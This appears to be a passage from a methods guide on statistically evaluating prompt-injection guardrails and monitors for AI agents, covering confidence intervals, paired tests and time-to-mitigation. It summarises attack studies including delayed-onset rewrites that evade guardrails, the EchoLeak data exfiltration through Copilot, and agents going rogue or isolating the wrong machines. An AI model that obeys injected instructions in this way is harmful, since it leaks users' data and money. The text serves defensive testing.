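Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, used a bootstrap of this kind to study whether approvals that a user gave an agent in earlier tasks help later injections succeed. They ran each of 508 AgentDojo cases with and without the stored approvals, and kept the two results for each case together in each of 2,000 resamples. After 64 earlier tasks, the stored approvals raised attack success by 35.1 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (95% confidence interval 30.6 to 39.5) and by 11.4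 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (7.8 to 15.6).

The clusters were combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal, though, so two attacks on the same task could fall into different clusters. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, and each one appears in more than five of the 508 cases on average. The interval for Gemini is about as wide as it would be if the cases were independent, so the clustering probably captured little of the dependence between them. Resampling whole tasks might have widened the interval considerably, but even with 2.6 times the variance it would run from about 28 to 42 points, which still excludes zero.

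The bootstrap cannot measure uncertainty when every outcome is the same. No attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in either condition, so every resample gave a difference of zero. Zhang and colleagues label this result "degenerate" and do not report an interval for it. Dinu and Zeba likewise warn that an interval of zero width is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

If A had stopped all 300 attacks, the bootstrap would give an interval of 100% to 100%, as would the normal method. The tester should then use the exact interval. Its lower limit is 98.8% if the 300 episodes count as independent and 94.0% if each of the 60 tasks counts once. The 94.0% is safer to report, because identical outcomes can't show how strongly the episodes are correlated.

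The bootstrap is also unreliable for results close to this extreme. For Llama 3.3 70B, attack success rose by 0.4 points, or about two cases, and the bootstrap interval had an upper limit of 1.1 points. A Wilson interval for two successes in 508 cases has an upper limit of 1.4%.

### Comparing two guardrails on the same attacks

Since A and B face the same 300 attacks, each episode has a result for both.

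| Invented attack episodes | B stopped the attack | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped the attack | 225 | 15 | 240 |
| A missed it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 255 | 45 | 300 |

Ignoring the pairing means treating the two block rates as if they came from separate sets of attacks. The variance of the difference is then the sum of the two variances, and the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from −1.1 to 11.1 percentage points. Aljumaily and colleagues use Newcombe's method for differences, which combines two Wilson intervals and gives the same limits after rounding when A and B are treated as independent samples.

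The paired calculation uses the fact that A and B had the same result in 255 of the 300 episodes. These episodes contribute nothing to the difference, which comes entirely from the 15 attacks that only A stopped and the 30 that only B stopped. If b and c are these two counts, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

This gives a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 for the unpaired calculation, and an interval of 0.7 to 9.3 points for the difference. Pairing makes the difference statistically significant without additional episodes, even though the separate Wilson intervals overlap (75.1% to 84.1% for A and 80.5% to 88.6% for B).

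McNemar's test is a related method that tests whether A and B are equally good. If they were, each of the 45 episodes on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The p-value of the exact test is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 30, which is 0.036.

Both results still assume that the episodes are independent. Clustering usually inflates the variance of a paired difference less than that of a single block rate, because a task that is hard for both guardrails lowers both rates and has little effect on the difference. If clustering inflated the paired variance of A and B 1.6-fold, the interval would become −0.5 to 10.5 and the p-value would rise to about 0.08. The result would still favour B, but it would also be consistent with A being equally good or slightly better.

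The tester can estimate the inflation from the spread of B's advantage across the 60 tasks, or with the cluster bootstrap. The coin-toss test can also be adapted to account for clusters. In each round, a program tosses a coin for each task to decide whether to swap A's and B's results on that task, then recalculates the overall difference. After many rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference is at least five points in either direction.

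Pairing works best when both results come from the same agent behaviour. If the agent runs separately with each guardrail, its randomness adds to the disagreements, so the paired interval is wider, though still valid.

Li and colleagues planned their analysis of PACE along these lines, comparing defences on identical cases, resampling whole tasks when several attacks shared one, and specifying the exact McNemar test. But they give only point estimates in their main tables and, consistent with that, do not claim statistical significance. Readers must therefore judge for themselves which differences are larger than chance would explain.

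### Including the uncertainty of the threshold

The intervals so far treat both thresholds as fixed, which is right for a team that will deploy A and B at exactly these settings. But if the claim is that B stops more attacks than A at a false-positive rate of 1%, the thresholds are estimates too. A different set of 1,000 calibration tasks would have produced different thresholds and therefore different block rates.

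To include this uncertainty, the tester resamples the calibration tasks and the attack tasks together:

1. Draw 1,000 calibration tasks with replacement, using the same draw for A and B.
2. Set each guardrail's threshold again, at the eleventh-highest task score in the draw.
3. Draw 60 attack tasks with replacement and keep all their episodes.
4. Apply the new thresholds to the scores recorded in those episodes, and calculate the block rates and their difference.
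5. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

As in calibration, the fourth step needs scores from runs in which the guardrails recorded their verdicts without blocking. For each episode, the tester keeps the highest score that arrived early enough to prevent the harm. In a given resample, the guardrail stops the attack if this score exceeds the new threshold.

In most resamples, between 0.5% and 1.8% of the original calibration tasks will score above the new threshold. How much this variation widens the block rate's confidence interval depends on how steeply the block rate changes with the false-positive rate. Suppose a guardrail's block rate rises by two points when its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.3%. The threshold then contributes a standard error of about two points, and the attack tasks contribute 3.7 points. The combined standard error is √(3.7² +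 2²) = 4.2 points, which widens the margin of error from about 7 points to about 8.

The effect can be much larger when only a few benign items determine the threshold, as with Liu's Llama-based judge. The bootstrap then becomes unreliable, because it can only reuse the few high scores in the data. With a budget of 0.1% and 1,000 calibration tasks, the threshold depends on one or two tasks, and only more benign data will help.

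### Repeated runs of one case

Since an agent may behave differently each time, testers often run every case several times. Five runs of the 300 invented episodes would produce 1,500 results, but these would still come from 60 tasks. If a test has T tasks with one case each and runs every case r times, the variance of the average is roughly

(variance between tasks)/T + (variance between runs)/(T × r).

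Extra runs shrink only the second term. In the bootstrap, all runs of a case therefore stay together with their task.

Zhang and colleagues also tested stored approvals on three real coding agents, with 55 cases and five runs of each case per condition. The approvals raised attack success by 24.9 percentage points on average. For one agent, Goose, the increase was 90 points in attacks that change the contents of a script the agent is going to run. That figure comes from ten runs per condition of only two cases, and the researchers acknowledge that having so few cases limits conclusions about this type of attack.

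If some cases have more runs than others, the tester also has to decide how to weight them. Suppose a guardrail stops one attack in all ten of its runs and misses another in both of its runs. Pooling the runs gives a block rate of 10 out of 12, or 83%, while averaging the two cases gives 50%. Dinu and Zeba define both versions. The average over cases is usually the better choice, because the pooled rate depends on which cases the tester happened to run most often. Dinu and Zeba also count an adaptive attack that takes several passes as a single trial, since its later attempts depend on the earlier ones.

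A language model that judges whether an attack succeeded adds its own randomness. In jailbreak tests by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered measured attack success by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature zero (the setting that minimises randomness).

### Episodes that fail for technical reasons

Some episodes end without a usable result because a model's server times out, a simulated tool crashes or the scoring program returns an error. For every rate, Li and colleagues record the number of successes, valid episodes, invalid episodes and technical failures. If more than 5% of the episodes behind a result fail, they leave that result out of the main table and report it separately with the causes. They also treat an episode as invalid if the agent should have called the guardrail but didn't.

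That last rule makes sense for a study of how accurately a guardrail classifies its inputs, but it can hide a weakness from a team choosing a product. A failure that could also happen in deployment, such as a guardrail timing out, should count as a missed attack if the agent would continue and as a block if it would stop. The denominator should exclude only failures of the test equipment.

Even a 5% failure rate can affect the block rate. Suppose 15 of 300 attack episodes fail and a guardrail stops 228 of the other 285, which is 80%. Its block rate over all 300 would be 76% if it had missed those 15 attacks and 81% if it had stopped them. That range is as wide as the difference between A and B, and the confidence interval doesn't account for it, because the interval is calculated as if the failed episodes resembled the rest. They may differ, since long episodes, for example, are more likely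 to time out and may also give the attacker more opportunities.

If episodes fail for a reason unrelated to the guardrail, the tester can rerun them. Li and colleagues reran ten cases that had failed because of a software dependency, using the same configuration. The tester should set the rules for reruns in advance and apply them to every guardrail. In a paired comparison, the tester must exclude an episode for both guardrails if it remains invalid for one.

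### Many comparisons

A report on several guardrails, models and types of attack can contain dozens of comparisons. If two guardrails are equally good and a tester compares them on 20 independent types of attack, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 64%.

Holm's correction, which Aljumaily and colleagues and Li and colleagues use, controls this risk. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four comparisons have p-values of 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The first passes because it is below 0.0125. The second exceeds 0.0167, so the procedure stops, and only the first difference counts as significant. The p-value of 0.036 for A and B, before the allowance for clustering, would fail if it were the smallest of two or more p-values.

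The simplest protection is to name one main comparison before the test, such as the overall block rates of A and B at the 1% budget, and treat the other comparisons as exploratory.

A count of wins across a large table can include differences that may be due to chance. According to Li and colleagues, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 columns of results. Many of the gaps are far too large to be chance. With the model gpt-5.6-luna, for example, PACE reduced the success rate of one type of AgentDojo attack from 99.05% to 8.11%. But the same model's result for plain-text attacks on WASP, a benchmark for web agents, also counts as a win, with 0% for PACE and 4.76% for the undefended agent. The WASP rates suggest 42 cases per column, so the difference is probably two attacks. If those were the only two cases with different outcomes, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value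 of 0.5.

### How many attacks a test needs

Detailed tables often report rates based on only a few cases. Li and colleagues tested which of PACE's three components matter by switching them on and off and running each version on 1,167 cases, 24 of them from WASP. The WASP attack success rates are all multiples of one twelfth, so each of the two attack formats apparently had 12 cases. If so, the reported fall from 8.3% with no defence to 0% with the full defence is a difference of one successful attack. The Wilson interval for one success in 12 cases is 1.5% to 35.4%, so the WASP results can't show which component helped.

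A tester can work out the required number of attacks in advance. Estimating a block rate p to within a margin of w takes about

1.96² p(1 − p) / w²

independent episodes, multiplied by the design effect. For a block rate near 80% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 246 independent episodes. With a design effect of 2.6 it is about 640, or 128 tasks with five injections each.

How the tester divides episodes among tasks matters as much as the number of episodes. The table assumes a block rate of 80% and a within-task correlation of 0.4.

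| Invented design | Attack episodes | Equivalent independent episodes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks with 5 injections | 300 | 115 | ±7.3 points |
| 60 tasks with 10 injections | 600 | 130 | ±6.9 points |
| 120 tasks with 5 injections | 600 | 231 | ±5.2 points |
| 300 tasks with 1 injection | 300 | 300 | ±4.5 points |

Doubling the injections in each task doubles the number of episodes to run but hardly narrows the interval. A task provides at most as much information about the block rate as 1/ρ independent episodes (2.5 here), however many injections it contains. More injections per task are still useful for trying new techniques or estimating what a persistent attacker could achieve, but adding tasks is a better way to get a precise block rate.

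For a comparison, the number depends on how often the guardrails disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, when the guardrails disagree on a share d of the attacks, a paired test needs about

7.85 × d / δ²

independent episodes. A and B disagree on 15% of the attacks, so detecting a five-point difference takes about 470 episodes. With the 1.6-fold inflation from clustering, it takes about 750, or 150 tasks with five injections. The invented test has only 60 tasks, and would detect a true difference of that size only about 43% of the time. Halving the difference to be detected multiplies the number of episodes by four if the share of disagreements stays the same.

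Before the test, the tester has to guess the block rate, the correlation and the share of disagreements. A pilot with 20 or 30 tasks gives rough values, and a cautious tester will plan for a higher correlation than the pilot shows.

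## Defining time-to-mitigation

Time-to-mitigation is the time, or the number of steps, from a stated start event until the attack can no longer cause harm. It can differ between guardrails that stop the same share of attacks, because some let attacks get closer to succeeding. For example, one guardrail may remove an attacker's email before the agent reads it, while another ends the session a second before the agent sends out tax documents. Researchers use different start and end events, so a tester has to define both before comparing figures.

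### Five moments in an attack

Suppose a guardrail monitors the email attack while the agent keeps working, so the agent doesn't wait for its verdicts.

| Moment | What happens | Step | Invented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The program adds the attacker's email to the agent's context | 1 | 2 s |
| Onset | The model proposes a search for tax documents | 2 | 5 s |
| First flag | The guardrail marks the search as suspicious | 2 | 7 s |
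| Mitigation in effect | The program ends the session | 3 | 9 s |
| Irreversible harm | Without the guardrail, the documents would leave the company | 4 | 12 s |

The tester starts timing at exposure, when the agent can read the attacker's email. This may be days after the email reaches the mailbox.

A flag leads to mitigation only if the program or a person acts on it, for example by cancelling the call, removing the text from the context, ending the session or revoking the agent's access. Suppose the guardrail in the table only alerts an administrator, who ends the session five minutes later. The first flag still comes at 7 seconds, but mitigation comes at 307 seconds, long after the documents were sent out.

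Harm becomes irreversible when the organisation can no longer prevent or undo it, and the tester has to define that moment separately for each attacker goal. Nobody can recall an email once it has left, but a bank may be able to cancel a transfer for an hour, and a team can restore a deleted file from a backup. If an attack does its damage in stages, for example by sending ten documents one at a time, the tester should use the moment the first document leaves.

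### Three delays

The timestamps give three measures:

delay from exposure = time of mitigation − time of exposure

delay from onset = time of mitigation − time of onset

margin before harm = time of harm − time of mitigation

In the example, these are 7, 4 and 3 seconds, or two steps, one step and one step.

The delay from exposure measures how long the injected text could influence the agent. The tester knows exactly when the text enters the context, and this moment doesn't depend on how the agent reacts. That makes exposure the better starting point for comparing guardrail A, which classifies tool outputs, with guardrail B, which judges actions. If a guardrail removes the text before the agent can read it, the delay is zero, and the time the check takes counts as overhead.

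The delay from onset measures how quickly a guardrail reacts once the agent starts to misbehave, which is useful for guardrails that judge actions. If the guardrail blocks the call that marks the onset, the delay is zero steps.

The margin before harm shows whether the guardrail acted in time and how much slower it could have been. A negative margin means mitigation came too late. A delay of four seconds from onset is fast enough when the agent needs seven seconds to find and send a document, but too slow when its first harmful action is a bank transfer. A team that wants a person to approve each intervention should check the margin first, because a reviewer who takes two minutes can't help when the margin is three seconds.

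Splitting the delay at the first flag also helps. In the example, 5 seconds pass between exposure and the flag, and another 2 before the session ends. A faster classifier would shorten only the 5 seconds.

### Steps, seconds and tokens

A step is one proposal by the model, together with the tool calls it triggers and their results. Steps are the right unit for measuring delay when the agent waits for the guardrail's verdict, because the attack can't take further steps during a slow check. Step counts also don't depend on hardware or server load, so another team can reproduce them.

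The delay in seconds matters when the guardrail runs alongside the agent or a person has to respond. If a verdict takes four seconds, an agent that completes a step every two seconds takes two more steps before the flag arrives, while a slower agent may take none. A delay in steps measured on one agent therefore doesn't apply to a faster one.

Tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, are useful for measuring wasted work. *StepShield*, the benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, reports a measure called "tokens saved". It divides the tokens from the flagged step onwards by all tokens from the onset onwards, and averages the result over runs in which the flag came at or after the onset. The benchmark's best monitor scores 91.2%. This score is a poor guide to how much harm the monitor would prevent, because it counts all tokens equally and a command that deletes a database may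 need only a few.

### How soon agents obey

The time available to a guardrail depends partly on how quickly the agent acts on an injection. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested nine open models on 576 attack scenarios in AgentDojo's simulated bank. They call a run hijacked if the agent uses the attacker's chosen tool because of the injection. The immediate compliance rate is the share of hijacked runs in which the agent does so at the next step after reading the injection. It ranged from 88.75% to 100%.

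A guardrail that runs one step behind such an agent would usually be too late. In banking, the call to the attacker's tool may itself be the harmful transfer, so the onset and the harm happen at the same time. The guardrail then has to remove the injection before the agent reads it, or hold the call until it has decided whether to allow it.

However, another result from the same study makes immediate compliance harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues also compared the agent's first action after the injection with the first action expected without an attack. For Qwen3-4B, the two differed in only 8.86% of hijacked runs, although its immediate compliance was 100%. In about 91% of those runs, the call to the attacker's tool therefore matched the expected action for the user's task. The agent may have made the expected type of call with the attacker's details, or the count may include ordinary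 transfers. As with the runs that Shaw rescored, a tester has to check a call's arguments to know whether it marks an onset. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

An attacker can also delay the onset on purpose. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the agent would make several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. They kept the attacker's goal, the target tool and the position of the injection the same. Attack success rose from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, which checks proposed tool calls. The rewriting changed the wording as well as the timing, so the study doesn't show how much of the increase came from the delay.

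In one attack, a user asks the agent to act on a landlord's notice of a rent increase. The injected text claims to correct a date in the notice. It tells the agent to update the standing order first, as the real notice asks, and then to send €50 in supposed arrears to the attacker's account. Onset occurs when the agent proposes this transfer, two steps after exposure. A guardrail that blocks the transfer at that point has a delay of two steps from exposure and zero from onset. A reader given only the delay from exposure might think the guardrail had reacted slowly.

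### Attacks without an onset

Onset is hardest to measure when a guardrail works well. If the guardrail removes the attacker's email, the model never proposes the search for tax documents. An attack that the guardrail stops in time also never reaches the moment of harm. The tester can learn the missing times only by running the same attack without the guardrail.

Leaving out runs without an onset distorts the average delay. Suppose one guardrail removes 80 of 100 injections before the agent reads them and stops the other 20 attacks four steps after onset. A second guardrail removes none and stops all 100 attacks two steps after onset. The first guardrail's average delay from onset is four steps and the second's is two, so the first looks half as fast even though it prevented 80 attacks from starting.

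Entering a zero for missing values can also mislead. Yang and colleagues define attack latency as the number of turns from exposure to onset, so it measures how long the agent keeps working normally after reading an injection rather than how quickly a guardrail responds. They set it to zero for clean runs and failed attacks. This does little harm in their study because they use latency to find and weight training attacks, and their search averages it over successful attacks only. In an average over all attacks, however, a zero could mean that the agent obeyed at once or never obeyed.

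Suppose an agent resists five of ten attacks and starts to obey each of the other five after four turns. The average latency is four turns among the successful attacks, but two turns if the failures count as zero. With that second method, an agent that resisted more attacks would have a lower average, as though it had obeyed sooner. A zero is correct only if the event happened when timing began. Attacks that a guardrail misses also have no mitigation time, and they need the statistical methods in the next section.

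Even in an unguarded run, someone has to decide which action was the onset. Yang and colleagues give a language model the attacked run and a clean run of the same task, and have it identify the first action that only the injected instruction can explain. An agent may take different routes through the same task even without an attack, so a difference between the runs isn't enough. Yang and colleagues report 100% "turn consistency", which means only that every reported turn passed a feasibility check, not that human reviewers would have chosen the same turn.

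*StepShield* told a language model at which step the agent should go rogue, and reviewers then checked the result. Their agreement on the onset was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Even so, if the labelled onset is one step too late, a flag at the true onset counts as premature.

### Replaying recorded runs

To find the times of onset and harm, a tester can record each attack with no guardrail running and then replay the recording to every guardrail. *StepShield* sets four rules for the replay. The monitor receives one step at a time, can't look ahead, and judges each action before it runs, and only its first flag counts. Every monitor sees the same run, so the tester can compare them in pairs.

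Counting only the first flag makes sense if that flag stops the task. If the guardrail only drops the flagged output, a false alarm at step 2 doesn't prevent a correct flag at step 8, so the tester should record every flag.

A recording also waits for the guardrail. If a tester counts only steps, a check that takes ten seconds seems as early as one that takes a tenth of a second. For a guardrail that runs alongside the agent, the tester can correct this with the recorded times. Mitigation comes before the harm if

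time the item became available + checking time + response time < time of harm.

In the email example, the model proposes the search at 5 seconds, the check takes 2 seconds, and ending the session takes another 2. Mitigation therefore comes at 9 seconds, before the harm at 12. If the check took 6 seconds, mitigation would come at 13 seconds, too late to prevent the harm even though the verdict would still be correct.

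Live runs show what the agent does after a block, which no correction can recover, and they include real delays from busy servers and slow tools. But the runs vary, and those with the best outcomes have no onset from which to measure time-to-mitigation.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), a simulator for agents that respond to security incidents, offers a partial solution. It can store the attacker's moves and reuse them whenever the scenario, step, attacker's state and defender's action are the same. The defending agent still acts live, but two defenders that take the same actions face the same attacker moves. Someone testing guardrails could store the agent's steps in a similar way, so that runs differ only after a guardrail intervenes.

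Replay is therefore better for measuring the delay from onset and the margin in steps. The tester can use live runs to measure time in seconds and to check whether blocked attacks stay blocked.

### Early among detected attacks, or among all

*StepShield* tested four monitors on 216 recorded runs of coding agents. In 108 runs, the agent went rogue at a known step, for example by copying secrets to an outside server. The other 108 were clean runs of the same tasks. Among the monitors, StaticGuard searches for 847 suspicious text patterns, and ConstraintGuard checks 23 categories of rules. LLMJudge asks GPT-4.1-mini about each step. HybridGuard uses StaticGuard first and passes uncertain steps to LLMJudge.

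The benchmark's main measure is the early intervention rate:

rogue runs first flagged from 0 to k steps after onset / rogue runs flagged at any step,

with k = 3 by default. The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the onset to the first flag, and is negative when flags tend to come before the onset. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged, of 108 | Flagged within 3 steps of onset | Early intervention rate | Share of all 108 | Intervention gap | Clean runs flagged |
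|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMJudge | 103 | 92 | 89% | 85% | −0.4 | 5.6% |
| HybridGuard | 82 | 33 | 40% | 31% | −2.7 | 44.4% |
| StaticGuard | 93 | 21 | 23% | 19% | −5.0 | 77.8% |
| ConstraintGuard | 26 | 2 | 8% | 2% | −5.3 | 25.0% |

StaticGuard's results show why timing is worth measuring. It flagged 86% of the rogue runs, a respectable detection rate on its own, but more than three-quarters of those flags came before the agent had done anything wrong. It also flagged most of the clean runs. Picking a step at random in every run would have given about the same early intervention rate, 24%.

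The early intervention rate leaves out missed attacks, so a monitor that flagged one attack at once and missed the other 107 would score 100%. *StepShield* acknowledges this and suggests multiplying the rate by the detection rate, which gives the share of all 108 rogue runs caught early. This can remove an apparent difference between monitors. When other models were tried as the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini had an early intervention rate of 97%, Claude Opus 4 had 93% and GPT-4.1-mini had 89%. But o4-mini detected fewer rogue runs overall, so the numbers caught within three steps were nearly equal, at 92, 93 and 92 out of 108.

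The main table in *StepShield* also seems to mix the two denominators. It lists an early intervention rate of 12% for a detector that flags half of the runs at a random step. Dividing by all runs gives that 12%. Among detected runs, the rate should be 24%, the same as for a detector that flags every run at a random step.

The small number of detections also limits what the test shows about ConstraintGuard. The table's caption gives 95% confidence intervals with margins of four to nine percentage points, based on 108 runs. But the intervals printed for LLMJudge and StaticGuard match their 103 and 93 detections, which are the right denominators for a rate among detected runs. For ConstraintGuard, two of 26 detections give a Wilson interval of 2% to 24%, a margin of 11 points.

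That interval just reaches the 24% expected from random timing, but *StepShield* calls ConstraintGuard significantly worse than random, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033. A one-sided test is justified if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the results, but StaticGuard's reported p-value appears to come from a test in the opposite direction, of whether a monitor is better than random. Doubling ConstraintGuard's p-value for a two-sided test gives about 0.07. The evidence that ConstraintGuard rarely catches attacks in time is much stronger, since it did so in only two of 108 runs.

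LLMJudge's 89% early intervention rate may not hold on other runs. The paper's appendix reports further experiments on a larger set of 1,278 runs, half of them rogue. On this set, LLMJudge's early intervention rate was 59% and its detection rate 62%, so it caught only about 37% of rogue runs within three steps, compared with 85% in the main test. Its false-positive rate was 36.4% instead of 5.6%. The researchers explain that the clean runs in the larger set came from the templates used to develop the detection patterns, which made them unusually hard for LLMJudge. This could explain the false positives but not the lower early intervention rate, which is calculated only from rogue runs. The four monitors ranked in the same order on both sets, so the ranking has better support than the 89% figure.

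LLMJudge's rate also depends on the window. On the larger set, it rose from 34% with a window of one step to 91% with a window of ten. A three-step window shows whether a flag came soon after onset, but not whether it came before the harm. If the rogue step deletes a database, a flag two steps later counts as early but comes too late to prevent the deletion. The monitors in this test only flagged recorded runs, so the results measure how soon they detect an attack, not how soon anyone stops it.

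A tester who applies the measure to injections has to change how it treats flags raised before the onset. *StepShield* gives these flags no credit because its agents have done nothing suspicious by then. In an injection test, the attacker's text is already present between exposure and onset, so only flags before exposure are premature. A flag between exposure and onset is the best result a guardrail can achieve after exposure.

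### Fast containment of the wrong target

Barnes tested agents in the simulator that investigate an attack on a company's network. They read logs, alerts and emails, some of which contain injections. They can isolate a computer, block an internet domain or reset a user's account while the attacker moves towards stealing data. Barnes ran each of four models on 40 incidents and recorded the time to first containment, which is the step number at which the agent first took one of these actions.

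| Model | Average step of first containment | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 100% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 8.6 | 75% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 92.5% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 62.5% | 45% |

GPT-5.2 was the fastest by far, but in 33 of 40 incidents it acted against at least one wrong target, such as a healthy computer. Time to first containment counts the first action even if it is wrong. Barnes therefore treats a later first action as a sign of more investigation.

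Waiting is harmful too, because the attacker keeps advancing during the 15 steps of an incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 incidents. The time to the first correct containment would be a better measure of whether speed helped. It should be counted from a defined moment in the attack, whereas Barnes counts from the beginning of the episode.

Barnes's false-positive rates can't be compared with rates on benign tasks, because every incident contains a real attack and a single wrong action makes the incident count as a false positive. But guardrails have the same problem, because a lower threshold can shorten the delay while producing more false positives. The tester should therefore measure delays for A and B at the thresholds already set by the 1% false-positive budget.

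### From a report to a deployed fix

Time-to-mitigation can also mean the time an organisation takes to fix a newly reported attack. This measures people and procedures, and is usually weeks or months.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how far apart the two meanings of time-to-mitigation are. In the attack described in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an outsider sent an email with instructions worded as a normal business request, which got past Microsoft's injection classifier. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and put confidential data in the web address of an image in its answer. The user's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker through a Microsoft Teams service. The user did not have to click anything, so almost no time passed between the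 answer appearing and the data leaving.

The fix took months.

| Event | Date | Approximate time since the report |
|---|---|---|
| The security company Aim reports the flaw to Microsoft | January 2025 | – |
| Microsoft attempts a first fix | April 2025 | 3 months |
| Microsoft deploys a fix on its servers | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Microsoft's advisory and Aim's research appear | 11 June 2025 | 5 months |

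The accounts agree on the sequence of events but differ slightly on how long the fix took. Fortune (2025), citing Aim's chief technology officer, reports that Microsoft took five months to address the issue, and The Decoder gives the same figure. Reddy and Gujral date the server fix to May, about four months after the report, so the five months may include the time until publication. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) confirms the publication date of 11 June and lists no known exploitation.

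As with a flag that stops nothing, it is unclear whether the April fix counts as mitigation. According to Fortune, Microsoft found further security problems around the vulnerability in May. A team that measured time-to-mitigation up to the first fix would have reported about three months, although the attack was not yet fully mitigated.

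## Estimating mitigation delay when some attacks are missed

An attack that a guardrail misses has no mitigation delay to record, so the average delay describes only the attacks that the guardrail caught. If the guardrail misses the attacks that take longest to stop, the average is lower than if it had caught them.

Two invented guardrails, A and B, illustrate the problem. Delay here is the number of steps the agent completes between exposure to the injected text and mitigation. It is zero if the guardrail removes that text or blocks the agent's first call after exposure.

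| Invented result for 300 attacks | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped with a delay of 0 steps | 240 | 225 |
| Stopped with a delay of 3 steps | 0 | 30 |
| Missed | 60 | 45 |
| Average delay of the stopped attacks | 0 steps | 0.35 steps |

B looks slower only because it stopped 30 attacks that A missed. In each of those attacks, the agent made three harmless calls before the harmful one, which B blocked. If B had missed them too, its average delay would have been zero, but its block rate would have fallen from 85% to 75%.

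Published results can give the same false impression. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors for agents that go wrong during a task, for example by looping or absorbing corrupted data. One check tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged 218 episodes, 215 of them within one step of when the failure began. But it caught only 46% of the episodes with corrupted data, so the typical delay over all of those episodes is much longer than one step.

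### Counting misses up to a horizon

A fairer average includes every attack, even the missed ones. The tester sets a horizon H and stops following each episode after H steps. An attack with delay T contributes min(T, H), and a missed attack contributes H, the longest delay the test allows. The average of these values is called the restricted mean.

With a horizon of ten steps, A's restricted mean is (240 × 0 + 60 × 10)/300 = 2.0 steps. B's is (225 × 0 + 30 × 3 + 45 × 10)/300 = 1.8 steps, so B now has the shorter delay.

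Both guardrails face the same attacks, so the tester can calculate B's advantage attack by attack. B is seven steps ahead in the 30 attacks that only B stopped, and ten steps behind in the 15 that only A stopped. The two tie on the other 255. B's average advantage is therefore (30 × 7 − 15 × 10)/300 = 0.2 steps. The differences have a standard deviation of 3.14 steps, which gives a standard error of 0.18 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.56. The test doesn't show that B is faster, even without adjusting for clustering.

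The result also depends on the horizon.

| Horizon (invented data) | A's restricted mean | B's restricted mean | B's advantage (95% interval before clustering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.05 (−0.20 to 0.10) |
| 10 steps | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 (−0.16 to 0.56) |
| 20 steps | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 (−0.09 to 1.49) |

Each missed attack counts as a delay equal to the horizon, measured in steps. A and B tie at a horizon of six steps. A does better at shorter horizons and B at longer ones, so the tester should fix the horizon before the test, as with the false-positive budget. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost*, a paper on medical statistics, also recommends fixing the horizon in advance and says the choice should have a clinical reason.

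*A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a proof that the usual interval remains valid, under mild conditions, when the horizon depends on the data. This helps a tester who doesn't know in advance how long the episodes will last, but it doesn't justify trying several horizons and reporting the most favourable one.

A good horizon covers the period in which an injection can still cause harm, and is short enough that the tester can follow episodes to its end. If nearly all successful attacks in unguarded runs cause harm within ten steps, ten is a reasonable choice. Calkins, Canan and colleagues (2018), in *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting*, chose a five-year horizon for a study of HIV patients for similar reasons. Most patients who started treatment did so within five years, and the most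 recent patients could be followed for at most five and a half.

No choice of horizon accounts for how much worse a leaked tax document is than three wasted steps, so the restricted mean should be reported with the block rate, not in place of it.

### Delay curves and episodes that end early

A delay curve plots the share of attacks mitigated by each step. A's curve stays at 80% throughout, while B's starts at 75% and rises to 85% at step 3. The two curves therefore cross, which can't be seen from either average. The restricted mean is the area above the curve up to the horizon. For B, 25% of attacks are unmitigated for the first three steps and 15% for the remaining seven, so the restricted mean is 3 × 0.25 + 7 × 0.15 = 1.8 steps.

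Medical trials more often summarise such curves with a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups among those who have not yet had one. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose the restricted mean as an alternative because the usual analysis assumes that this ratio stays constant over time. The ratio clearly isn't constant for A and B, because A stops slightly more attacks at step 0 and only B stops any at step 3.

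If the tester follows every episode to the horizon, they can draw the curve just by counting. But a simulated mail server may crash at step 2, before the guardrail has stopped the attack or failed to. Such an episode is censored, meaning observation ended before the event of interest occurred.

The Kaplan-Meier method uses a censored episode for as long as it lasted. At each step, it calculates the share of attacks still under observation that remain unmitigated, then multiplies these shares together:

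S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

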